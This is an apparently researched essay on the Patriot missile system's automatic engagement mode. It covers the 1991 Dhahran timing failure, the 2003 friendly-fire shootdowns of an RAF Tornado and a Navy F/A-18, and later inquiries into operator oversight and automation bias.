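Much of what outsiders know about the automatic mode comes from John Hawley, an engineering psychologist and former air defence officer who began studying Patriot for the Army in the late 1970s. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) describes the semi-automatic mode as a small step beyond Hawk, an older American air defence missile, and the automatic mode as a much bigger one. An engineer at the main contractor told him that the company had adapted the automatic mode's logic from Safeguard.

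Safeguard was the first operational American defence against long-range ballistic missiles. The Army deployed it briefly in the 1970s and gave it up as part of an arms control agreement with the Soviet Union. Once a person authorised it to start, the computer fought nearly the whole battle. Hawley thinks this was reasonable for a system that would have fought at the edge of space at the start of a nuclear war, when people would have accepted very high risks. Patriot works in the lower atmosphere, where the radar picture is more cluttered and the computer is more likely to mistake one kind of object for another. Hawley calls Patriot's logic "brittle", meaning it handles clear cases well and unusual or ambiguous ones badly. By his account, the Army included an automatic mode in Patriot because it was available and might be useful in some Cold War battles.

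Hawley's main criticism does not depend on the story about the contractor's engineer, which rests on his memory of one conversation. He argues that the automatic mode was nearly all-or-nothing, with few "decision leverage points" at which operators could influence how the computer reasoned. The 1987 manual does list something operators can do at every stage. They can narrow the search, drop a track, relabel it, change the weapons control status or hold fire. But most of these are either settings chosen beforehand or ways of blocking a shot, and operators can block a shot in time only if they first notice that the computer is wrong.

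Hawley and his colleagues concluded before 1984 that the automatic mode was unsuitable against ordinary aircraft. He recalls that the first guidance to units was not to use it. Yet the U.S. Army manual of February 1987 calls automatic the "preferred engagement mode", on the grounds that future battles would be very intense. Hawley says some people in the Army had favoured the automatic mode even before Patriot entered service, and the manual may reflect their view. If he is right about the first guidance, official policy had moved towards automatic fire before Patriot could engage ballistic missiles.

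### Why ballistic missiles favoured automatic fire

From 1988 the Army upgraded Patriot to give it a limited ability to hit tactical ballistic missiles. Patriot was originally designed for targets flying at up to about Mach 2, according to *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. The Scud ballistic missiles that Iraq used in the 1991 Gulf War flew at about Mach 5, or nearly 1,700 metres a second. At that speed, an operator would have less than six seconds under the time budget worked out earlier.

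Hawley accepts that the semi-automatic mode could not cope with ballistic missiles, because the steps of an engagement are too many and too quick for a person to authorise one by one. In *The Human Side of Automation* (2005), Hawley, Mares and Giammanco write that Patriot engaged ballistic missiles in a "fully automatic, operator-monitored mode" in both wars against Iraq. In their terms, an operator who switches to automatic for such an engagement is trading control to the computer.

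Missile defence also changed where Patriot would be deployed. The U.S. Army's *Patriot Battalion and Battery Operations* (1997) calls tactical ballistic missiles perhaps the most alarming air threat outside Europe. According to the manual, Patriot units were expected to arrive early in a campaign to protect the ports and airfields through which American forces enter. Crews therefore had the strongest reason to use automatic mode in places where friendly aircraft were likely to fly.

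### The disputed record of 1991

Iraq launched 86 Scuds at Saudi Arabia and Israel during the Gulf War, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Scud War, Round Two*. General Norman Schwarzkopf, the American commander, once gave Patriot's record as 33 out of 33, and President George H. W. Bush put it at 41 out of 42, as Time's *Was Gulf War Hardware Oversold* recounts. By 1992 the Army had lowered its claimed success rate to 70 per cent in Saudi Arabia and 40 per cent in Israel. Steven Hildreth of the Congressional Research Service told a House committee that the Army's 1991 data would support a claim of only one destroyed warhead.

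Part of the difficulty was deciding what counted as a success. The Patriot missiles of 1991 exploded near their targets, which could break up a Scud or knock it off course but still leave the warhead to fall and detonate.

The evidence was also poor. Patriot's project manager had earlier claimed 70 per cent success overall, but GAO examined two documents behind the claim and found that they did not support it. One covered only a third of the engagements in Saudi Arabia and counted a Scud as destroyed unless someone had found warhead damage on the ground, so a Scud that missed its target and fell in empty desert could have counted as destroyed. GAO's later review, *Operation Desert Storm* (1992), found strong evidence of a kill in about 9 per cent of cases, such as a disabled Scud with Patriot fragments in it. It found weaker evidence in another 16 per cent, such as radar data showing that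 the Patriot had passed close by.

Theodore Postol, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, went further and concluded that Patriot had not destroyed any Scud warheads. His conclusion relied heavily on 140 videos shot by television crews, according to GAO's *Postol's Video Analysis* (1992). Lewis and Postol (1993) acknowledge that the objects' positions are uncertain because television has only 30 frames a second. At Mach 5, a Scud moves about 56 metres between frames.

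Better data could have settled the matter, but Patriot had no built-in recorder. American commanders had portable recorders but did not connect them because they feared that doing so might shut the system down. The early claims of near-perfect success were clearly wrong. The 9 per cent is only the share that auditors could document well, and the true figure is still unknown.

The Army was nevertheless confident in Patriot after the war. Hawley (2007) writes in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* that the culture that developed afterwards emphasised "Reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question." Even a perfect record against Scuds would not have justified this trust, because the hit rate measures how well Patriot destroyed real ballistic missiles, while the danger to friendly pilots came from the computer mistaking other objects for missiles. Hawley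 heard anecdotal reports that such mistakes in automatic mode had caused near misses with friendly aircraft during the war.

### Dhahran, 25 February 1991

The worst Patriot failure of the war came on 25 February 1991, when a Scud hit an American barracks near Dhahran in Saudi Arabia. It killed 28 soldiers and, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, wounded 98. Alpha Battery, the Patriot battery protecting the nearby air base, did not fire at the Scud. GAO traced the failure to the way the battery's computer converted time.

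The computer counted time in ticks of a tenth of a second from when the crew switched it on. To predict a Scud's position, it had to convert this count into seconds by multiplying it by one tenth. One tenth can't be written exactly in binary, just as one third can't be written exactly in decimals. The computer, a 1970s design, could hold only 24 bits of the number and dropped the rest, which caused an error of about 0.000000095 seconds per tick. There are 36,000 ticks in an hour, so the error was 0.0034 seconds after one hour and 0.34 seconds after 100 hours.

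The timing error was enough to make the radar search in the wrong place. When the radar first detected something that resembled a Scud, the computer calculated where it should appear next and set a small region around that point, called the range gate. If the object appeared inside the gate, the computer confirmed it as a Scud and tracked it. The computer ignored anything outside the gate. As the timing error grew, the gate shifted away from the target by an amount that depended on the target's speed.

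| Hours since the last restart | Timing error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The Army's Patriot Project Office told the auditors that the system would lose a Scud once the gate had shifted by half its size. The gate shifted that far after about 20 hours of running. Alpha Battery had been running for more than 100 hours, so its gate had shifted about five times as far.

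The Army had designed Patriot to move often and operate for only a few hours in each place, but in the Gulf it stayed put to guard fixed sites and ran for much longer. The Israelis, who did use data recorders, discovered the problem. On 11 February the project office received their data, which showed a shift of 20 per cent after eight hours. Army officials thought this was unusual because they assumed other crews did not run their systems for so long. They wrote a correction anyway and released it on 16 February. The shift grew in direct proportion to time, but the officials did not use the Israeli figures to calculate how many hours it would take for Patriot to become useless.

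On 21 February the office warned units that "very long run times" could shift the gate, but did not say how many hours that meant. Restarting the computer would have reset the clock in 60 to 90 seconds. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

Putting the battery in semi-automatic mode would not have helped, because the computer could not track this Scud in either mode. The crew could have prevented the failure only by restarting the system earlier. To do that, they needed to know that it had to be restarted and how often.

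### Warnings before 2003

In 1992 Hawley was working on another project at Fort Bliss in Texas, then the home of the Army's air defence school. He read the research on people and automation and concluded that the Army would run into trouble if it kept using Patriot in automatic mode. He raised this with the people who developed the system and its training but, by his own account, made no progress. He then wrote a paper to focus the discussion.

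The paper stayed unpublished until 2005, when Hawley and colleagues issued it as an Army report. It warns that operators who only supervise can lose track of the situation and, over time, their skills, and it argues that designers and trainers must prepare for this. The published text discusses the 2003 war and cites research from the late 1990s, so readers cannot tell from it how much of the warning was already in the 1992 draft. Hawley reports that a warrant officer who investigated the 2003 shootdowns told him the paper had predicted everything.

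The Army's own operational tests, in which soldiers use equipment in realistic conditions, are firmer evidence. After the 2003 war, Hawley reviewed about 20 years of Patriot test reports and assessments. A series of tests had shown that the automatic engagement logic sometimes misclassified tracks. Software upgrades did not fully fix this, and the information did not reach operator training or unit procedures. Developers kept looking for technical solutions and assumed that operators would catch the remaining errors, but no test checked whether they could. When tests did reveal problems with human performance, officials often attributed them to training and promised to fix them later, but mostly did not.

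Hawley includes his own profession in this criticism. Since the mid-1980s, the Army has had a programme called MANPRINT to make sure that soldiers can operate the equipment it buys. Its early reviews of Patriot dealt largely with controls, display symbols and users' opinions, and later reviews changed little as the system became more automated. Hawley found no discussion in them of whether operators could still supervise the system effectively, and no mention of the Vincennes, although specialists had discussed that case widely. It is harder to say that the Army ignored a clear warning, because although test reports recorded the misclassified tracks, the specialists best placed to explain the danger did not warn of it in their official assessments.

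Meanwhile the Army made its crews less able to catch such errors. After 1991 it lowered the experience level of Patriot crews and cut individual and crew training. Its posting practices tended to put inexperienced soldiers in key positions in the control stations and battalion centres. Units taught air battle operations much as they taught equipment setup, as a routine to master, and judged crews by how well they performed the drills. A drill can teach an operator which button to press when a ballistic missile symbol appears, but it gives little practice in deciding whether the symbol is right. Hawley rejects the common belief that a more automatic system needs less skilled people. Patriot users entered 2003 still believing that the system would not confuse an aircraft with a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile.

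## The three Patriot friendly-fire incidents of 2003

The United States and its allies had 54 Patriot batteries in the region, 41 of them American, when they invaded Iraq in March 2003. Coalition aircraft flew more than 41,000 sorties, according to the U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004). No Iraqi aircraft took off during the war, so any military aircraft on a Patriot screen was almost certainly friendly. The news agency UPI quoted Philip Coyle, a former head of operational testing at the Pentagon, asking why Patriot crews were shooting at aircraft at all. In both fatal incidents, the crews believed the aircraft were missiles.

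Hawley counts 11 engagements by American Patriot units during the invasion. Nine destroyed Iraqi ballistic missiles and two destroyed friendly aircraft. In a third friendly-fire incident, an American fighter pilot fired at a Patriot radar.

### False missiles before the invasion

Some Patriot crews had seen errors on their screens weeks earlier. Robert Riggs, a Dallas television reporter, lived with an American Patriot battalion in Kuwait from February. In *Blue On Blue*, Riggs (2004) describes screens that showed ballistic missiles where there was nothing and sometimes showed friendly aircraft as missiles. Once, soldiers in the battalion's operations centre were watching a missile symbol when an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, ran in shouting at them not to shoot. The soldiers told Riggs that they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18.

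One of the battalion's officers wrote daily reports on the false tracks for higher command. Raytheon's trainer tried to reproduce the tracks for crews to practise on, but could not. A battery in Jordan had met the same problem before the war. According to an internal Army report that Riggs quotes, nobody passed this on to the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait.

These soldiers knew that a symbol could be false. When a neighbouring battery shot down the first Iraqi missile of the war, one of the soldiers at its controls wondered at first whether the missile was real. But the soldiers had no reliable way to tell a false symbol from a real one in the time available.

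### The RAF Tornado, 22 March

A Patriot missile hit the British fighter-bomber Tornado ZG710, the second aircraft of a pair returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. Its two crew members, Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams, died instantly. The missile hit at 11:48 pm GMT on 22 March, which was 2:48 am on 23 March in Kuwait, so sources give both dates. The fullest public account is the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the findings of an RAF Board of Inquiry. The Board had the aircraft's data recorder, the wreckage, and statements from British and American witnesses.

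The Tornado's IFF had a fault that its crew did not know about. Before engine start, ground crew had tested Mode 4, the encrypted form of IFF, and found it working. An RAF missile unit that regularly checked departing aircraft also logged no fault. Yet the Board found no firm evidence that the Tornado answered any IFF query during the mission. The most likely cause was a power supply failure, and investigators learned that some power failures might not show up in the cockpit. The navigator checked the switches at the right times, but their positions did not show whether the transponder was working. The RAF had a procedure for aircraft returning without IFF, but Main and Williams could have followed it only if they had known about the fault.

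The Patriot battery had arrived in Kuwait only a month earlier, according to Space War's *UK Faults Self And US For Plane Shootdown*. Its main task was to protect ground troops from missiles, though its rules of engagement also let it fire in self-defence. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a nearby battery, and they could not see the battalion's wider picture of the airspace.

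The battery also had no codes loaded for Mode 1, an unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used in Iraq. The Board thought the missing links to headquarters might have made the codes harder to get. McCarthy (2013) explains in an engineering thesis, *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention in Ground Based Missile Systems*, that batteries normally receive such settings over the data link. Without it, the crew would have had to get the codes from another source and type them in. With no Mode 1 codes, the battery relied on Mode 4 alone to recognise friendly aircraft.

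As the Tornado approached the base, its pilot began to descend. McCarthy calls this a combat landing, in which the aircraft stays high until it is close to the runway and then dives. The pilot was following the published procedures for speed and height. The Board found that the Tornado might have taken a different route if the people who wrote those procedures had considered where the Patriot batteries were and where their missiles might fly.

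The battery's computer compared the descent with its criteria for anti-radiation missiles, which were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide. The Tornado's flight path matched them, and the missing IFF reply also counted towards the classification. The computer displayed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the battery. The Board thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

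The crew had been watching for ballistic missiles. They sent an IFF query, received no reply and, believing they were under attack, launched a missile. The Cove, an Australian Army website, reports that the battery was under "weapons tight", which permits fire only at hostile tracks. The restriction did not protect the Tornado, because the computer had already classified it as a hostile missile.

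The crew's IFF query added little because the computer had already used the lack of a reply to classify the track, and a second query to the same broken transponder would also get no reply. Information from other sources might have corrected the classification. The other Tornado in the pair had a working IFF, according to The Cove, and air traffic control had cleared ZG710 to land. The Board thought a crew with a better picture of the airspace would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a faulty IFF. But McCarthy doubts that the crew could have got an answer from headquarters in time over the radio relay.

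It is less clear whether the Mode 1 codes would have helped. The Board concluded that their absence made the accident more likely. Mode 1 would have given the crew a second check if the power failure had disabled only the encrypted part of the transponder, but if it had disabled the whole transponder, there would have been no Mode 1 reply either.

The RAF Board named eight contributory factors. Five concerned Patriot: its missile classification criteria, rules of engagement, firing doctrine and training, the isolated operation of the battery, and its IFF procedures. The other three were the Tornado's IFF, the routing of aircraft and the instructions to aircrew. US Central Command put more weight on the Tornado's IFF. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004) reports its finding that the IFF failure had led Patriot to misidentify the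 aircraft. Both inquiries found that the Patriot crew had followed their rules of engagement, and Central Command found no negligence and disciplined no one.

The British explanation is more complete. Patriot would not have fired if the aircraft's transponder had sent a working Mode 4 reply. But some transponders will fail in 41,000 sorties, and Patriot should not mistake an aircraft for a missile when its transponder fails.

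### Ten seconds, one minute or three minutes

The RAF Board estimated that the Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire on the Tornado, and The Times' *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004) also gives 60 seconds. The Cove reports that three minutes passed between the Tornado's classification as a missile and its destruction. These figures are compatible, because the three minutes include the interceptor's flight and any delay before the crew started to consider the track.

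Some accounts give a third figure, under 10 seconds, but the RAF Board's published findings do not support it. It may come from descriptions of a different task. CBS News' *The Patriot Flawed?* reports that an operator who sees a ballistic missile symbol has "just seconds" to override the computer. The figure may also reflect how urgent the threat looked. The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance, an American advocacy group, writes that the crew saw a track that would hit their radar within seconds.

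The best estimate of the time for the decision itself is one minute, which is long enough to check a track's speed and height and ask another unit about it over a direct line. The Board thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The longer a crew watches, the easier it is to tell a missile from an aircraft. For example, a missile flying at 600 metres a second covers 36 km in a minute, while an aircraft flying at 250 metres a second covers 15 km.

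Waiting would have been dangerous if the missile had been real, because it would have been aimed at the battery's own radar. UPI describes a simulation, presented at a 1995 workshop, in which Patriot crews waited 60 seconds after acquiring a target before they fired. This cut the likelihood of friendly fire by 86 per cent and let no additional hostile aircraft through. However, the simulation dealt with aircraft, and a crew with one minute before a missile arrives cannot wait that long. The battery crew's training had also stressed speed and trust in the system, with little practice in spotting false alarms.

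### The F-16 that fired on a Patriot radar, 24 March

In the next incident, about 50 km south of Najaf in Iraq, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, and the pilot fired an anti-radiation missile that damaged the radar. Nobody was hurt. Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*, which reports Central Command's first statement, dates the incident to Monday 24 March. CBS News gives 25 March, the day of the statement.

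The pilot believed that the radar belonged to an enemy missile system, according to CBS News. The Air Force also insisted that he had not known it was a Patriot, according to a Trench Art article that draws on Benjamin Lambeth's history of the air war. Another F-16 pilot was unapologetic, pointing out that the Patriots now had one fewer radar to aim at aircraft. His remark shows how much some pilots had come to fear Patriot, but is not evidence that the pilot who fired knew what he was shooting at.

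It is uncertain how close the battery was to firing. The Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing* describes the radar lock as preparation for a launch and credits the pilot with averting disaster. But Patriot radars had locked on to many other friendly aircraft without a launch. The pilots of those aircraft had manoeuvred hard, dropped chaff (strips that confuse radar) and called airborne controllers to get the batteries to break their locks.

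It is also unclear who was at the controls. UPI repeats a newspaper report that the crew had taken cover from incoming artillery and left the battery in automatic mode. If so, nobody was there to stop a launch. But Riggs, who was with the battery, told CBS News that he remembered a white flash, after which everyone thought they were under Iraqi mortar fire. The reported artillery may have been the F-16's missile, in which case the crew took cover after the attack, not before it.

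Like the crew that had shot down the Tornado, the F-16 pilot received an automated warning of an imminent attack and fired on friendly forces in self-defence.

### Launchers on standby

After the Tornado was lost, a British commander, Group Captain Simon Dobb, said the Americans had re-evaluated Patriot's rules of engagement and assured his crews that there was "no danger of inadvertent engagement", UPI reported. Within two weeks, a Patriot had shot down another friendly aircraft. Riggs saw no change in the rules in the battalion he was following.

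Hawley describes one measure that did reach the batteries, an instruction from commanders to put launchers on standby while the rest of the system stayed in automatic mode. The computer could still find a target, classify it and select it for engagement, but no missile could launch until someone returned a launcher to ready. Commanders apparently wanted each track checked again before the system fired.

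The measure depended on everyone in the chain of command remembering which mode the batteries were in. When a battery was in automatic mode with a ballistic missile track waiting, the launcher's status could be the only thing preventing a shot. Changing that status to "ready", which sounds like a step before the decision to fire, then had the same effect as pressing the engage button.

### The Navy F/A-18, 2 April

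Lieutenant Nathan White was flying an F/A-18C back to the aircraft carrier USS Kitty Hawk, with his squadron commander in a second F/A-18. Shortly after midnight they were near Karbala in central Iraq, on the invasion route to Baghdad. Intelligence officers had told the nearby Patriot battalion to expect heavy missile attacks there, possibly with chemical warheads.

Central Command published a summary of its investigation 20 months later. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports Central Command's account of how the error spread. One battery identified the jet as an Iraqi missile and told the battalion command post, which labelled the track a missile. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, also detected the jet and concluded that it was a missile heading for the battery and the troops it was defending. The operators became "increasingly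 confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile".

The agreement between the two batteries was weaker evidence than it seemed, because they used the same kind of radar and software, and the same conditions could cause the same error in both. The command post had no radar of its own, so its confirmation depended on what other units reported.

According to Riggs, who relies on unnamed Army sources, the second battery, Echo, had a track on its screen with a launch point in Iraq and an impact point at Echo's own position. The track looked more convincing than any of the false ones the crew had seen, so that experience may have made them more confident in it. Their radars also showed friendly aircraft in the region, and the command post had a second track that it could not identify.

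Seconds before the predicted impact, an officer at the command post gave Echo an order that Hawley quotes as "Bring your launchers to ready." By his account the officer, the battalion's tactical director, only wanted the battery to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, and the first available launcher fired. Hawley thinks the director either did not know this would happen or forgot it under pressure. Riggs also describes an order to bring the launchers up, followed by an automatic launch of two missiles. The crew could have called up data showing whether the track was moving at the speed of a missile or an aircraft, but the missiles launched before anyone could check.

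White saw the missiles and radioed his commander. As he turned to escape, he reported that they were following him. His father told CBS News that it was probably over within four seconds. On the ground, the crews saw what they believed was a ballistic missile vanish from their screens and celebrated a successful interception.

About 160 km further south, another battery, Alpha, nearly shot down the second F/A-18, according to Riggs. On Alpha's screen, the aircraft had suddenly changed from an unknown track to a ballistic missile. The battery had orders to launch, but it was further from the front, so its officers had more time to examine the flight data, and they held fire. The next day, Echo's screen showed 15 ballistic missiles at once. The battery had lost contact with the command post and had authority to shoot, but its officers no longer trusted the system and did nothing. The tracks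 were probably friendly aircraft.

If these reports are right, people could catch the computer's errors under some conditions. Alpha's officers had time to look at the data, and Echo's officers on the second day had just learned from White's death that a convincing track could be false.

### Where the accounts of the F/A-18 conflict

The accounts disagree about the order. According to Central Command's summary, the command post ordered the launch of two missiles, while Hawley writes that it ordered launchers to be made ready and the launch followed automatically. Both may describe the same words, since Hawley calls the order "tantamount to an order to engage". Hawley had read documents from the inquiries and interviewed people who knew the cases, and Riggs had published a similar description of the launch 13 years earlier, so the account of an automatic launch is reasonably well supported.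 Only Hawley claims that the director did not mean to fire, and Riggs's report that Alpha had orders to launch fits Central Command's version better.

It is also unclear what the crews were looking at. Central Command said they mistook White's F/A-18 for a missile, and Hawley wrote the same in 2007. But in 2017 he described a false track caused by electromagnetic interference with the radar, with no real object behind it. The interceptor was a PAC-3, a newer Patriot missile that uses its own seeker to find its target as it gets close. It searched for a ballistic missile, found none and homed in on the F/A-18, which happened to be nearby.

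Whether the track was White's aircraft or a false one affects what a careful operator could have discovered. The aircraft's true speed would have been far too low for a ballistic missile, and an IFF query might have brought a reply. If the track was false, its data might have looked just like a missile's, and there was no transponder at that position to answer. An Army board decided there had been enough evidence to abort the engagement after launch, but Hawley dismisses this as hindsight. According to Riggs, none of the battalion's data recorders were working, so the question may never be settled.

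The sources also disagree about blame. The Central Command investigation found that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures, according to *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, an NBC News report. The summary gave no details, so the violation could have been the order itself, a missing check before it or something else. Hawley maintains that the crews in both fatal cases did what the Army had trained them to do. He reports that the Army board recommended a formal reprimand for the tactical director, but a Central Command spokeswoman told The Washington Post that no disciplinary action was warranted. The board's recommendation may have been dropped when the head of Central Command had the findings reviewed before their release.

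### An approved error and an unintended launch

The crew that shot down the Tornado knew they were firing. The computer had misidentified the aircraft, and the crew approved the launch without any independent information about the target. To avoid the shot, they needed either better information or the confidence to wait.

In Hawley's account of the F/A-18 shootdown, nobody chose the moment of launch. The tactical director believed the track was a missile, the same kind of error as in the Tornado case, but had not yet decided to fire. The director needed to know how the battalion's own weapons were set. Better information about the target would have helped only if it had arrived before the order about the launchers.

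The standby measure technically put a person in the loop, because no missile could launch until someone acted. But that is little protection if that person does not know the action will fire the weapon. Semi-automatic mode, with its engage button, would have been clearer. Even that might not have saved White, because Echo's crew believed a missile was about to hit them and might well have pressed the button.

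If Central Command's version is right and the command post deliberately ordered the launch, the two cases are much more alike, because people in both accepted a false classification and ordered fire. The standby measure would then have given commanders the second look they wanted, but they would have failed to catch the error.

### The orders that restricted Patriot fire

The Air Force had operational control of Patriot units during the war. After the F/A-18 was lost, it took away their authority to fire, even in self-defence, according to Hawley. A battery could then fire only when an Air Force controller specifically authorised the shot. Commanders also barred crews from putting launchers in fully automatic modes, as Trench Art reports, and told pilots to use unencrypted IFF, which was more reliable. The restrictions may have taken time to reach every unit, since Echo reportedly still had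 authority to fire the day after White's death.

The ban on automatic modes addressed how the F/A-18 launch had happened, but it would not have stopped a crew from approving a mistaken launch themselves. The Air Force's order covered that case too. It would have required the battery that shot down the Tornado to ask a controller first and hold fire if no answer came. This would have saved Main and Williams, but it would have left the crew defenceless against a real anti-radiation missile if they could not reach a controller.

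The decision was a bigger problem for defence against ballistic missiles, because a battery often has too little time to call a controller and wait for permission. Hawley writes that it in effect took Patriot out of the fight. The batteries did not fire again during the invasion, and there were no more ballistic missiles for them to engage, so nobody found out whether a controller could have authorised a shot in time.

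## What the inquiries and later research say about operator oversight

Investigators of the 2003 shootdowns agreed on most of the failures but gave them different weight. Some stressed that the crews lacked the information to recognise friendly aircraft. Others stressed that the Army's system design and training discouraged crews from questioning the computer. The two views lead to different remedies, such as better transponders in the first case and more sceptical crews in the second. A better transponder does little unless crews are willing to doubt their screens, and they also need a second source to check them against.

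### The Defense Science Board's findings

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee of outside experts that advises the US Secretary of Defense, set up a task force that spent ten months examining Patriot's performance in the war. The full report is classified, but the published summary called Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. The batteries had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they protected, and data from other sensors confirmed eight of the interceptions. The friendly-fire incidents were harder to explain because each involved a long chain of failures, and there was often too little data to establish exact causes.

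The Board identified several weaknesses, including Mode 4, the encrypted form of IFF, which "performed very poorly". The same fault had appeared in many training exercises, and the Board was puzzled that nobody had gathered enough support to fix it. It recommended repairing Mode 4 and adding other protection, such as safe corridors for returning aircraft.

Another problem was the lack of a shared picture of the airspace. The Board found that Patriot batteries, Aegis ships and airborne radar planes lacked the communication links to exchange data and the ability to match tracks from different sensors, although people tended to assume they routinely did both. A battery could be "very much alone", and in some cases even its link to its own battalion was weak.

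The Board also criticised the Army for using a largely automatic operating protocol and training Patriot operators to trust the software. The Board thought such a design would be needed against heavy missile attacks, but Iraq had sent only nine missiles towards Patriot's defended areas in 30 days. According to an unclassified extract that Hawley quotes, the full report recommended moving towards a "man-in-the-loop" philosophy. It also recommended training crews on confusing scenarios that included surprises.

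These remedies would have helped in different cases. The table gives a rough judgement for the Tornado and for the two accounts of the F/A-18 shootdown. In one account the computer misclassified the jet, and in the other it displayed a track for an object that did not exist.

| Remedy | Tornado | F/A-18, if misclassified | F/A-18, if the track was false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable IFF | Would probably have prevented the shot | Might have prevented it | No transponder at that position to reply |
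| Shared air picture | Useful if it reached the crew within a minute | Useful if it reached the crew within seconds | Other radars could have shown that no missile was there |
| A required decision to fire | The crew did decide to fire | Would have added a pause | Would have added a pause |

Only the shared picture could have helped in every case, and the Board believed the armed forces were a long way from having one.

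### The Patriot Vigilance project

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre at Fort Bliss, asked the Army Research Laboratory for help. As Hawley recalls the email, Vane asked how to get operators to be vigilant at the right moment when the job was "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." He wanted an explanation of how the air defence branch had reached a point where such incidents were almost inevitable, not another reconstruction of each shootdown.

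Hawley led the study, which became known as the Patriot Vigilance project. In the summer and autumn of 2004 his team read the inquiry documents, interviewed people who knew the cases, and watched crews train and operate the system. They reported to Vane in October.

The team's explanation begins with what it calls undisciplined automation, in which designers automate every function they can and leave the rest to the operator, without working out what the remaining tasks are or whether a person can do them. In Patriot, the main remaining task was to notice when the computer had misclassified a track. The Army had not passed on what its tests showed about such errors, and its culture, drills and posting practices after 1991 left crews poorly prepared to catch them. The team concluded that these conditions had already produced automation bias by the time the war began.

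There is evidence for each link in this chain, but the team worked backwards from two failures. The same design, culture and training also produced nine correct engagements, and the team had no differently trained crews for comparison. Hawley had been warning about the automatic mode since 1992, so he was not a neutral investigator. The Defense Science Board reached similar conclusions about training and operator control, which gives his account some support, but both groups relied partly on the same inquiries.

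It is also hard to show that the individual crews were biased. Automation bias means accepting a machine's output without the checking it needs, so it applies only if the crew had a way to check. The crew that shot down the Tornado sent an IFF query and got no reply. They could also have watched the track for longer, which the RAF Board thought would probably have revealed the mistake. Hawley says that crew had less than 10 seconds to decide, while the RAF Board estimated a minute. The longer figure fits his argument better, because training can help only a crew that has time to use it.

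The team recommended developing more expert crews and changing the system so that soldiers, not the computer, made the final decision to fire. Some of these recommendations were adopted, as Hawley describes in Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* (2011). Developers added a setting called Weapon Safe, which requires an operator to consent explicitly to each engagement. It replaced the practice of putting launchers on standby, so an order to ready the launchers could no longer fire a missile.

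Expertise proved harder to improve. Hawley's team and the air defence school tried a new form of training with soldiers from a working Patriot unit. The soldiers practised hard problems repeatedly with expert instructors. The trial went well, and units could later buy the extra training equipment. But the Army made little effort to adopt the teaching method, which the team considered the most important part. It also kept moving soldiers to new jobs, although research suggests that reaching even a basic professional standard in such work takes several years.

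### The proposed reprimand

The Army's board of inquiry recommended a reprimand for the tactical director whose order preceded the missile launch against the F/A-18, because the director had not terminated the engagement once the missile was in the air. But the board also concluded that Patriot was too deadly a weapon for crews with so little training.

Hawley thought the reprimand was unwarranted. The board reviewed the evidence knowing that the target was friendly, which the director had not known at the time. To abort in time, the director would have had to realise within seconds that a launch had happened, that the track was false or misclassified, and that the interceptor could still be stopped.

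There is a reasonable argument for holding the director responsible. An officer who controls several batteries should know which mode they are in, and in Hawley's account the director either did not know or forgot. If nobody is answerable for such a lapse, the Army's requirement for "positive human control" means very little. Hawley complains that officials treated the requirement as met when there was "a warm body at the system's control station". But the board's stated reason was the failure to abort, which is harder to defend as grounds for a reprimand than not knowing the mode. Punishing the director would also have left the next crew with the same equipment and training.

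### Rare errors and even rarer missiles

American Patriot units made two wrongful engagements in 2003. That was about 0.005 per cent of the 41,000 coalition sorties, but 18 per cent of the units' 11 engagements, a rate Vane considered unacceptable.

Both figures are correct. The second is so high because there were very few real missiles. The Defense Science Board put the ratio of friendly to enemy objects at about 4,000 to one. When targets are that rare, even a very accurate classifier will produce a large share of false alarms. The table changes only the number of real missiles, with the number of sorties and the error rate held constant, and assumes that Patriot engages every real missile.

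| Real missiles | Wrongful engagements | Share of all engagements that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 100% |
| 9 | 2 | 18% |
| 90 | 2 | 2.2% |
| 900 | 2 | 0.2% |

In a war like that of 2003, with nine correct engagements and 41,000 sorties, keeping wrongful engagements to no more than 1 per cent of the total would mean allowing at most *x* of them, where *x* / (*x* + 9) = 0.01. This gives *x* = 1/11, or one wrongful engagement in 451,000 sorties, which is 1/22 of the 2003 rate.

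This calculation treats every sortie as one equal chance of a mistake, although many aircraft never flew near a Patriot and others passed several batteries. The Board estimated that batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, since 41,000 sorties and about 60 batteries allow up to 2.5 million pairings. By that count, the error rate was closer to one in a million. The calculation also counts the F/A-18 as a misclassified aircraft. If the track came from radar interference, the number of sorties is the wrong denominator for that case.

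Two events are also too few to establish a rate. If such errors occur at random and independently, any true rate between about one in 5,700 and one in 170,000 would be consistent with the record. The errors were probably not independent, because the batteries shared software, training and commanders.

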